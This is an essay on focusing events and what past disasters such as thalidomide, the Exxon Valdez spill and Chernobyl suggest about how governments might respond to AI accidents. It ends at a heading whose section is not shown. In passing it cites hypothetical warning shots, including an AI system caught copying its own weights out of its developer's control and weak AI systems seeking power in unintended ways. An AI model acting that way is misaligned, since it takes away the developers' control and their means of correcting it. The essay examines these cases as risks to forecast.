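# Focusing events and what they show about how governments will respond to AI

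## What a focusing event is and why AI forecasts rely on it

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon, harmful event, such as an oil spill or a mine explosion, that draws attention to a problem. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Political scientists have studied such events since the 1980s, mainly to find out when disasters lead to new laws. Many people who estimate the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to do visible damage before it does anything irreversible, and expect governments to step in after that damage. If they are right, the worst outcomes are less likely. Research on earlier hazards offers evidence on whether governments usually step in after a disaster, how soon, with what kind of rule and for how long.

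An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumption. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% if governments do nothing new. She thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that a serious but survivable accident comes first, and a 2 in 3 chance that governments respond to such an accident with rules that remove the danger. The chance of both is one half, so her estimate drops to 10%. If she had put the chance of an effective response at 1 in 5, her estimate would have been 17%. Her view of the technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her view of governments.

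Published estimates contain a similar step, usually less openly. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity fails to get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, as quoted in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020). This figure covers every large risk, including AI, and allows for the efforts Ord expects people to make as the dangers grow. Assuming business as usual, he would have put it about twice as high. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to catastrophe and reaches roughly 5% by 2070. Carlsmith later raised this to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*. People can interrupt the path to catastrophe through what Carlsmith calls correction, which means noticing that an AI system is gaining power nobody meant it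 to have and stopping it. He thinks it overoptimistic to rely on early accidents to bring about an adequate response.

In the spring of 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a workshop where participants put numbers on this assumption. They gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict the computing power allowed in AI training runs by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, compared with 10% without one. These figures are rough, because only five or six people answered each question on average. The organisers defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Participants were imagining an event that had already caught a government's attention, and they still thought restrictions unlikely.

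Differing expectations about the response also help explain why informed people disagree so widely about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, most of them generalist forecasters with strong records, and 11 experts worried about AI. After eight weeks, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried expert put it at 20%. Disagreement about how adequately society would respond to dangers from advanced AI was one of four key sources of the gap. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed the change to the greater attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

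Few people in the AI debate have checked the assumption against the historical record. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists among its open questions a study of past warnings and what leads to effective change after them.

### Birkland's definition

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely, to cover a policymaker's personal experiences as well as disasters. In *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland (1997) replaced this with a definition that has five elements and that a researcher can apply to a list of cases. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote Birkland's definition in full in *During Disaster* and still regard it as the standard.

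A focusing event must be sudden, which leaves the companies and agencies responsible for the problem little time to prepare a defence. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that nobody in the field can schedule such an event to their advantage, as campaigners can with a rally.

A focusing event must be relatively rare. Fatal car crashes are sudden and harmful, but they happen every day, and most get no attention beyond the victims' families and local papers.

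A focusing event must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. An accident that kills nobody can therefore qualify if people can see from it what might have happened.

The harm, actual or possible, must fall on a definable area or on a "community of interest", meaning people who share a circumstance rather than a location, such as airline passengers or patients on the same drug. This element fits some AI harms awkwardly, because a chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries and have little in common besides using it.

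Lastly, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. This distinguishes events from indicators, which are statistics that specialists often use to detect a problem long before anyone else. Officials who learn of a problem first can choose how to present it, or say nothing. If managers at an AI company disclose an internal accident six months after it happens, the accident fits this element poorly until they disclose it.

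A crisis can be very large without being a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not one, even though it took over the agendas of Congress and the news media, because it was not sudden, experts had expected it, and it was not confined to one area. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic grew fast enough to affect governments much as a sudden disaster would.

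Strictly, this definition describes a *potential* focusing event. Birkland added the adjective because an event can have all five features and still draw little attention. How focal it was becomes clear only afterwards, from its effects. Birkland looks for these in the two years after the event, though he grants that some fade sooner and others take much longer to appear. He adds that policy change is not guaranteed.

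The word "potential" in "potential focusing event" matters most when researchers count how often disasters lead to laws. If twenty ferries sink and new safety laws follow five of the sinkings, a researcher who studies only the sinkings that "focused" the legislature will find a law after every one and conclude that disasters reliably produce laws. A researcher who starts from potential focusing events will count all twenty sinkings and find that laws followed one in four.

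### From an event to an enforced rule

At least six steps separate a disaster from a working rule, and a response can stop at any of them. The first step after one of those ferries sinks is attention, when newspapers and broadcasters cover the sinking and politicians mention it in speeches. A legislative committee then holds a hearing, at which the operator and the maritime inspectorate have to answer questions. A member introduces a bill to require more lifeboats. If the legislature passes the bill and the head of state signs it, it becomes a statute. Statutes seldom settle technical detail, so this one orders an agency to set the number and type of lifeboats. The agency drafts a rule, takes comments from shipowners, publishes a final version and sets a date for compliance. Enforcement starts after that date and requires inspectors with a budget and the power to keep a ferry in port.

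Real cases do not always follow this order. An agency that already has the legal power can issue a rule without a new statute, and a court can halt a published rule. But the sequence shows why a count of bills reveals little. In the United States, a single member of Congress can introduce a bill, several members can introduce near-copies of the same one, and most bills die in committee. Many proposals may even accompany deadlock. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, rival groups may try to crowd out everyone else by repeatedly promoting their own version of the problem and its solution.

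The same authors also warn that a new law doesn't prove legislators have learned anything from a disaster, because many such laws only send more money to existing programmes without examining whether they work. Even if each of the six steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, only about a quarter of disasters would end in an enforced rule.

### Reliability, speed, durability and direction

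A forecaster who wants to use the historical record needs four quantities from it.

Reliability is the share of potential focusing events that are followed by a binding rule within a stated time. The time limit matters because a legislature that hasn't acted two years after an event may do so within ten. A rule counts even if the event didn't cause it, and some rules were already in progress and would have been adopted without the disaster.

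The speed of a government's response depends on two lags. The enactment lag runs from the event to the signing of a law, and the implementation lag runs from the signing to the day the law's requirements become binding. If legislators pass the ferry law in eight months and shipowners have four years to comply, passengers wait almost five years for the lifeboats. Reporting only the enactment lag makes the response look much faster than it was for the people at risk.

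Durability is how long a rule stays in force at its original strength. Rollback happens when a legislature repeals the rule or weakens it by amendment, a court strikes out part of it, or a government leaves the statute unchanged but stops paying the inspectors.

Direction is whether the response tightens control of the hazard, loosens it or deals with something else. Governments could plausibly loosen control of AI even after a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then argue that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If governments let them, a study that recorded only whether governments "acted" would count that decision as a success.

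Reliability is an example of a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a defined group of past cases. That group is called the reference class, and choosing it can matter more than any later calculation. A forecaster could compare an AI system that shuts down a power grid with industrial accidents, cyberattacks or failures of financial software, and might get a different answer from each. Some of the worried experts in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues doubted that base rates help much with a technology as transformative as they expect AI to be. One of them argued only that nobody should begin with extreme confidence, since different reference classes point to different starting estimates.

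### Near misses, slow harm and warning shots

A near miss is an event that could have caused grave harm but caused little or none. The 2026 LessWrong post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists the example of an AI system caught copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of its developer's control. A near miss can meet Birkland's definition, which includes possible harm, but it leaves no victims to testify at a hearing.

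Slow harm builds up over years with no single event to mark it. In the early 2000s American doctors began to report a rise in deaths from opioid addiction, and the trend in the numbers drew policymakers' attention. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, adds that governments often ignore such changes. Writers on AI worry about the same pattern, called "frog boiling", in which people get used to each small step and never react to the overall change.

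Writers in the AI debate use "warning shot" in several senses. Here it means an event short of catastrophe that makes extreme future risk credible to the public or to governments. Carlsmith uses it more narrowly, for cases in which fairly weak AI systems seek power in unintended ways and people catch and correct them, possibly inside a laboratory. Another LessWrong post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, defines a "convincing" warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. This definition makes its author's hope clear, but it includes the response in the term's meaning, so the prediction that a convincing warning shot would change policymakers' minds is true by definition. Birkland's word "potential" avoids the same mistake by leaving open whether a response follows.

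### The kinds of evidence

Theories of policymaking describe how an event might lead to a law and what else has to be in place, but not how often this happens. The most important condition is a policy window, the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Case histories show in detail whether a particular disaster changed the law, but authors tend to pick disasters that famous laws followed. This creates selection bias, in which cases enter a sample because of the outcome being studied. A full count avoids this bias by including every disaster of one kind in one country over a long period. It gives a true measure of how reliably those disasters led to laws, but only for that hazard and country. Statistical studies compare places or years with and without an event, which helps separate the laws a disaster caused from those that would have passed anyway.

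Dated chronologies show how long after a disaster a law was passed. But they usually start from laws that passed, so they leave out disasters that had not led to a law by the time the researcher stopped looking. Statisticians call these cases censored, and dropping them makes legislatures look quicker than they are. Records of amendment and repeal show how long rules last, but many of these cases are censored too, because the rules are still in force and nobody knows when they will end. Experiments on near misses test how individuals judge a risk after a lucky escape, so applying their results to governments requires a further inference. AI incidents are the most direct evidence but also the most limited, since most are only a few years old and rules may still follow.

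## Theories of how an event becomes a law

*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) notes that scholars of regulation often say crises produce new rules but have seldom tested the claim. It also gives exceptions. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps led to no significant change in American regulation, and Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a crisis. A theory of focusing events therefore has to explain why some disasters change the law and others don't. It should also rule out some outcomes, because a theory that fits every outcome can't help anyone forecast.

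### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon based his theory on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently there. Officials notice problems through statistics, evaluations of existing programmes or disasters. Specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician wants them. Meanwhile, elections, lobbying and the public mood change the political situation. When the streams meet, they briefly open a policy window.

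Someone has to bring the streams together, and Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates, inside or outside government, who have a favourite proposal and look for a problem to attach it to. After a disaster, they argue that it would have done less harm, or never happened, if the government had already adopted their plan. Birkland sees the USA Patriot Act, which widened police and intelligence powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a model case. The American right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and Congress passed it within seven weeks of the attacks, long before legislators had a diagnosis. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them and reported in 2004.

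Kingdon also thought that a disaster rarely leads to action by itself. The transport specialists he interviewed mentioned air crashes only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year. People can put one crash down to bad luck, but two close together look like a trend. Later research that DeLeo and colleagues cite also found that single events tend not to open policy windows, and that officials are more likely to act once they have accumulated experience of a problem, some of it from neighbouring places.

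Kingdon would be wrong if legislatures regularly passed substantial laws soon after disasters for which nobody had a proposal ready. A researcher who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find an earlier proposal and a favourable mood, so researchers have to record the existing proposals and the mood before a disaster to test this fairly.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain why most policies hardly change for decades and then change a great deal at once. Political leaders can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of committee members, officials and industry representatives, who make minor adjustments and mostly agree with one another. Baumgartner and Jones call such an arrangement a policy monopoly. It lasts as long as the subject has a good public image,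 because outsiders then have little reason to interfere. Once the image turns bad, other committees and agencies claim a role. Their involvement brings more criticism, which draws in still more outsiders, and the monopoly can collapse within a few years.

American nuclear power is their best-known example. For years, the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted the industry, ran policy with a single joint committee of Congress, and the public image of reactors was of cheap, safe and plentiful energy. By the mid-1970s that image had become one of danger, several committees shared oversight, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for regulating the industry but not promoting it. According to Birkland, Baumgartner and Jones consider civilian nuclear power to have been practically dead as a policy option by 1974. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania,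 which many people blame for the industry's decline, happened in 1979. Anyone who compared policy just before the accident with policy well after it could easily credit the accident with a change that was under way five years earlier.

If punctuated equilibrium is right, most policy changes will be tiny, a few will be enormous, and not many will fall in between. Steady, moderate tightening of rules in proportion to the harm each accident did would count against the theory. It gives a reason to expect a large policy change at some point after an issue's image has changed, but no way to predict when it will come or which accident will trigger it.

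### Rival coalitions

Paul Sabatier concentrated on people who stay in one policy field for a decade or more, including officials, lobbyists, scientists and journalists. In his advocacy coalition framework, they form rival camps with different beliefs about how serious a problem is and what the government should do. Members seldom abandon these beliefs, and they interpret new evidence to fit them, so an environmental campaigner and an oil executive will draw different lessons from the same oil spill. The spill affects policy by changing each camp's resources, such as public sympathy, donations or a friendly committee chair. If the weaker camp gains enough, it can overturn the stronger one's policy. DeLeo and colleagues point out that the framework treats recessions and shifts in public opinion, as well as disasters, as shocks that can change the balance between camps.

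A disaster can also help both sides of a dispute over regulation, because donors who want stricter rules give more and so do donors who fear them. On this view, an accident may leave both sides angrier and better funded without changing the law.

Sabatier thought that the effects of policy disputes often take a decade or more to appear, so anyone who looks for a response within two years could miss them. His framework would be hard to defend if the leading members of a camp often changed sides after an accident, or if major laws passed while the balance between the camps stayed the same.

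### How attention grows and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave a reason why windows close. He divided public attention to a problem into five stages. In the first, only experts and interest groups worry, though conditions are usually at their worst. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, and politicians promise a solution. In the third, people learn what the solution would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Drivers, for example, dislike smog but keep buying cars. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged or bored and others avoid thinking about the problem. By then, another problem is usually entering its second stage. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, but agencies and programmes created during the alarm almost always survive.

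Downs thought this cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. These problems are also not exciting to watch, or no longer are.

His evidence was his own impression of American politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his theory in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by counting the times the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. They found 2,071 such changes. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, 67% of the changes in environmental policy happened in the 1970s. Peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, where the data cover the years before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher after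 the peak than before.

This supports Downs on the survival of institutions, but a reorganised agency isn't necessarily stricter, and counts by decade can't show whether attention lasts six months or three years. Downs's own example of a surviving institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the War on Poverty. Congress abolished its successor in 1981, although some programmes the office had started, such as Head Start, continued.

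Opponents of regulation can exploit this cycle by waiting. Birkland observes that groups defending the existing law need only hold on until the pressure to "do something" eases and the costs of acting become the main topic. If public attention stayed high for many years while the problem remained unsolved and expensive, that would contradict Downs.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers an explanation of how alarm spreads, which Downs says less about. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Suppose a newspaper reports a chemical in a town's water. One resident knows nothing about the chemical but assumes her worried neighbours have good reason. Another has doubts but keeps quiet because he does not want to seem callous. Both add to the impression of general alarm,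 which makes the danger easier to imagine and the next person more likely to join in. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade and use the term availability entrepreneurs for people who deliberately try to start one.

They grant that such campaigns often do good by forcing a debate about neglected problems. But they also describe cascades that they think led to harmful regulation, including the alarms over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They would insulate civil servants more from public pressure. If they are right, the strictness of rules should depend more on how much the public talks about a hazard than on how many people it kills, and a close match between rules and measured risk would be evidence against their theory. Cascades can also divide a country, because they often stay within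 one region or political group. Two groups that rarely talk to each other may come away from the same accident with opposite convictions.

### Contests over blame and meaning

Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell's theory of crisis exploitation centres on this kind of disagreement. In their account, politicians and interest groups compete after a disaster to establish how serious it was, who is to blame and what has to change. Some treat it as an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning, some as a threat to a system that deserves defending, and some as proof that the system has failed. They compete over both who stays in office and what happens to policy, and the two contests can end differently. For example, a minister's resignation may satisfy the demand that someone be held responsible and leave the policy unchanged.

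Officials have an obvious interest in calling a disaster unforeseeable because, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, the claim shifts responsibility from human error to chance. It can work even when specialists had warned of the disaster for years, as long as few people outside the field had heard them.

In *From Crisis to Reform*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) conclude that research gives little reason for optimism to people who believe that crises lead to reform, and that whether reform follows depends partly on which interpretation of the crisis wins. The theory would be wrong if reform were equally common whether the public saw an accident as a fluke or as a failure of policy. To test this, researchers would have to judge which interpretation had won before they knew what happened to the law, since otherwise they could infer the winner from the result.

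### Who turns up after a disaster

The four hazards in Birkland's *After Disaster* led to different kinds of politics, in large part because of who had organised around each one beforehand. Seismologists and engineers had formed a community that wanted research and safer buildings, and had helped to win a federal earthquake programme in 1977. When an earthquake struck, they were ready to testify about preventing damage from the next one. Congress gave hurricanes plenty of attention too, but no comparable group had worked out a preventive policy and was pushing for it, so members talked mainly about how much relief money victims would get and how fast it would arrive.

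Organised groups took opposing sides in the debates over oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland reports that after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmentalists testified to Congress more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil company representatives testified less often, and when they did they spoke about spills in general. The balance of testimony had shifted towards the critics, and Congress ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill law. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry was keen to testify. The accident had killed nobody and done no visible damage, so the industry could present it as evidence that its safety systems worked. Both sides had hardened their positions before the accident, and the legal changes that followed were less concrete.

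Testimony records show who mobilised but don't prove that mobilisation produced the law. With only four hazards, other differences between them could explain the results, such as oil spills producing more striking television images than reactor damage. Still, the earthquake and hurricane comparison is hard to explain by attention alone.

In the 2019 paper, Birkland argues that a disaster often widens the debate at first, as every group attaches its own explanation and remedy, whereas he used to assume that it narrows the debate by making the causes of a problem clearer. After September 11, the discussion of aviation security went well beyond passenger screening and cockpit doors, to many measures that specialists had already been debating. The debate then narrows to what a legislature has the power and the votes to do, which may not be what would prevent the next disaster. Birkland also suggests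 that a disaster with a perfectly clear cause could make change harder, because compromise needs some vagueness and the people who stood to lose would know at once what to resist.

### Predictions to check against the record

The theories overlap enough that one case history can seem to confirm all of them. These predictions are specific enough to fail.

- Laws come sooner after disasters for which somebody had already drafted a proposal. If enactment lags are the same with and without one, Kingdon's account loses much of its force.
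- Hazards with an organised community of experts and advocates produce more rules aimed at prevention. Other hazards produce hearings and relief money.
- Polarised fields yield fewer binding rules per disaster, even if they yield more bills and speeches.
- Attention falls away within months or a few years, so most of the laws that a disaster causes pass early. A steady flow of such laws over ten years would count against Downs and suit Sabatier better.
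- The same disaster can strengthen opposite camps, so governments of different parties may respond in opposite directions. An average across all of them could then be close to zero although the disaster had large effects in many places.
- Several disasters close together change more than a single disaster that does the same total harm.

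## What thalidomide, the Exxon Valdez and Chernobyl show

American drug law offers two examples of a policy window opening, twenty-five years apart. By 1937 Congress had spent four years on a bill to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by then, but Congress still had not passed it.

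That September the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and the law required nothing more. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the legal power to seize the remaining stock only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution".

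FDA commissioner Walter Campbell used the deaths to argue for a new law. Congress added a section on new drugs to the old bill, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. From then on, a manufacturer had to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

Campbell also mentioned poisonings that had not produced a law. Dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years, and cinchophen, a remedy for painful conditions such as rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. The FDA knew about both and wanted stronger powers, yet Congress passed the bill only after the elixir poisonings.

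### Thalidomide in the United States

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors elsewhere also gave for morning sickness. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA a month earlier, thought the company's evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She kept asking for more evidence, although the company complained to her superiors. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and the drug came off the German market.

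Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. He introduced a bill in April 1961. One version would have required the owner of any drug patent to license it to competitors. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed Kefauver's proposals, which the White House did not support at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee removed the licensing requirement before sending the bill to the full Senate on 19 July 1962.

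Officials in Washington had heard about thalidomide well before then. In April, Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen the injured babies in Europe, described them to Kelsey and a colleague, and she later told members of Congress. A few newspaper reports followed, with little effect. Kefauver and his staff, whose bill was short of support, then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The paper ran it on the front page on 15 July. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* notes that this was eight months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany and Britain.

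Kefauver is a very clear example of Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, because he helped turn a foreign disaster that few Americans had heard of into a national scandal. The measured lag between event and law also depends heavily on the starting date, since the law came 87 days after the *Post* story but more than ten months after the drug's withdrawal in Germany.

The committee's chairman, James Eastland, told the Senate that after the story broke, the committee reopened a bill it had already finished (Congressional Record, 1962). President Kennedy sent seven amendments, which he called essential in his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962). On 20 August the committee voted unanimously for a stronger version. Both houses passed the final bill without a dissenting vote, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

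The new law required substantial evidence that a drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe. It ended automatic approval, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it. Drug factories had to register and submit to inspection at least every two years, and researchers had to obtain patients' consent to experiments. The FDA took over regulating prescription drug advertising and could immediately suspend a drug that posed an imminent hazard.

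Kefauver's three-year investigation produced the bill that Congress later strengthened, so TIME's *Medicine* (1962) oversimplified in crediting the law to the shock over thalidomide rather than to the investigation. Eastland's account shows that some provisions owed little to the scandal. The August amendments made only minor changes to the section on factory registration and none to the one on record-keeping. Congress might have passed a weaker law that year without the scandal, though the opposition Kefauver faced makes this far from certain.

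The best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, also had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market by using the safety rule of 1938. The restrictions on clinical trials did address the problem directly. In what it called a clinical trial, the company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed it on to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients. About ten of the 17 American babies with thalidomide injuries were born to women who had received it this way, and in the other cases the parents had brought the drug from abroad. Kefauver never got his compulsory licences, because the scandal was about safety and did not strengthen his argument about prices.

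### The same drug in Britain and West Germany

Thalidomide injured about 5,000 children in West Germany, nearly 300 times the American number. People there could buy it without a prescription. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* describes a country with no effective drug law and a government friendly to its pharmaceutical industry, which was the world's second largest. West Germany did not pass a comprehensive law on drug approval until 1976, and it took effect in 1978.

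British officials were already quietly discussing reform when the disaster became public, but Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and the Act came into force only in 1971. It covered only new drugs. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, thousands of older drugs stayed in use without further review. A committee began to assess them in 1975 and finished in 1990.

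Of the three countries, thalidomide did the most harm in West Germany and the least in the United States, yet the United States acted faster than West Germany. The United States already had a bill in its final stages, a senator who badly wanted to pass it and an agency that had reviewed new drugs for more than twenty years. These advantages probably explain much of the difference, but three countries are too few to separate their effects from those of other differences, including the political influence of each country's drug companies. Still, the comparison doesn't support the prediction that a worse AI accident will bring a quicker law.

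### Fourteen years of oil spill bills

The Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Eight days earlier, Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina had introduced a bill on liability and compensation for oil spills. He had been introducing versions of it since 1975.

In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989), Jones gives an exasperated history of these attempts. The House committee he later chaired approved a bill in every Congress from 1975 onwards, and the full House passed a bill in five of those Congresses. The Senate passed its own versions twice. Nearly everyone agreed that the owner of a leaking tanker should pay, and that an industry-financed fund should cover what the owner could not. They disagreed over whether the federal law should override state liability laws and clean-up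 funds. An override would have given shippers and insurers a single set of rules, but states with stricter laws would have lost them.

Large spills kept happening while the argument went on. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed a bill by 322 votes to 59 the following September, but the Senate did not pass its version until October 1978, ten days before the session ended, which was too late to reconcile the two. By then the Amoco Cadiz had lost 68 million gallons off the coast of France. In 1979 a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, began a nine-month leak that released about twice as much as the Amoco Cadiz.

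Alarm over a different disaster, the buried chemicals at Love Canal, set the oil bill back by shifting Congress's attention from oil to hazardous waste. In 1980 the bill's supporters attached it to what became the Superfund law on toxic sites, but negotiators removed it before the final vote. The Reagan administration opposed the bill from 1981 until 1984.

Congress did approve one part of the law in 1986, a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the fund, on condition that it passed the rest by a deadline, which it later extended to the end of 1990. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground, a bill was pending, the funding was arranged and the deadline was less than two years away.

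Even so, the law took almost 17 months. In June 1989 Jones's committee was still arguing about state laws, and voted 26 to 16 to override the states' liability rules. The House passed its bill in November by 375 votes to 5, but negotiations with the Senate then stalled again. In June 1990, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) reported that little had happened in the joint committee and that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push it to act. Both houses then approved the final text unanimously, and President George H.W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August.

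The Act greatly increased what polluters could owe, set up the fund and phased in double hulls for tankers. It also let the states keep stricter liability laws, which meant Jones's side had given way on the question that had blocked the bill for years. The spill had probably made it too embarrassing to hold up the whole bill over that point.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the Exxon Valdez alone. Moorman and Stone's *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* attributes the unanimous vote partly to three other spills within 24 hours of one another in June 1989. *30 Years Ago*, from NOAA, the federal agency for oceans and the atmosphere, places these off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in Galveston Bay, and lists several more before the Act passed. This fits Kingdon's observation that officials can dismiss one accident as bad luck more easily than a series.

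### Chernobyl and Fukushima

When a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government at first told its neighbours nothing. Workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Soviet officials did not give a full account until a meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, in late August.

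By the end of September, the IAEA's member states had adopted two binding treaties. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others when radiation from an accident may cross its borders. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how countries ask for and offer help.

Five months is unusually fast for a treaty. The 1997 ban on landmines, which was also negotiated quickly, took about 14 months, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years. The IAEA had several advantages. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals. The agency employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties. In 1984 and 1985 it had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on sharing information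 about accidents, which the drafters could build on.

The treaties were also modest. They dealt with the secrecy that had angered the Soviet Union's neighbours, but did not require any country to build or run its reactors more safely. Countries did not adopt the first binding treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. If a forecaster counts Chernobyl as proof that a disaster can bring countries together to control a dangerous technology, eight years is the better figure for the delay.

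The March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale for nuclear accidents. The IAEA had 25 more years of experience by then, and it was clear that a tsunami had cut the power to the reactors' cooling systems. This time its members agreed on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have strengthened the requirements for reactor design. At a 2015 conference, the convention's members could not agree on the amendment and issued a non-binding declaration instead.

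One likely reason for the difference is that Fukushima did much less damage outside its own country. Another is that countries already had a legal duty to warn their neighbours, which had been obviously missing in 1986. But some national governments reacted strongly. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records that Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and that Germany decided to close all of its reactors. Whether Fukushima is classified as a failure therefore depends on whether a researcher counts treaties or national decisions.

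### Conditions that successes and failures share

In all four successful cases, somebody had done much of the drafting before the disaster. The drug bill of 1938 was five years old, Kefauver's was in its second year and the oil spill bill was in its fourteenth. An institution was also ready to use the new powers or negotiate them, and the cause of the harm was clear. Nobody could seriously dispute that diethylene glycol had poisoned Massengill's customers or that the oil in Prince William Sound came from the Exxon Valdez.

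These conditions may well make a law more likely or bring it sooner, but they do not guarantee one. The same histories contain disasters that met all of them and led to nothing comparable. When the Argo Merchant broke up near Nantucket, there was a recent bill, a committee eager to pass it and no doubt about whose oil it was. People went on dying from dinitrophenol while the drug bill sat in Congress. After Fukushima, Switzerland supplied a draft for discussion at the IAEA.

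Selection bias makes these failures easy to miss. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the journal *Natural Resources and Environment*, calls crisis followed by legislation a familiar pattern. In its examples, Superfund followed Love Canal, an American law on chemical emergencies followed the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Oil Pollution Act followed the Exxon Valdez spill. Each link is reasonable, but the list includes only disasters that were followed by laws, so it would look the same if Congress had ignored a hundred others.

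Adding more famous cases would not solve the problem. Suppose 50 disasters happen, 40 of them while a suitable bill is pending. Laws follow eight of those 40 and none of the other ten. A historian who studies the eight laws will find that a bill was pending every time and may conclude that a pending bill is what matters. A pending bill does help in this example, but a forecaster who expects a law after every disaster with a bill pending will be wrong four times out of five.

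## Selection bias, and a full count of American coal mine disasters

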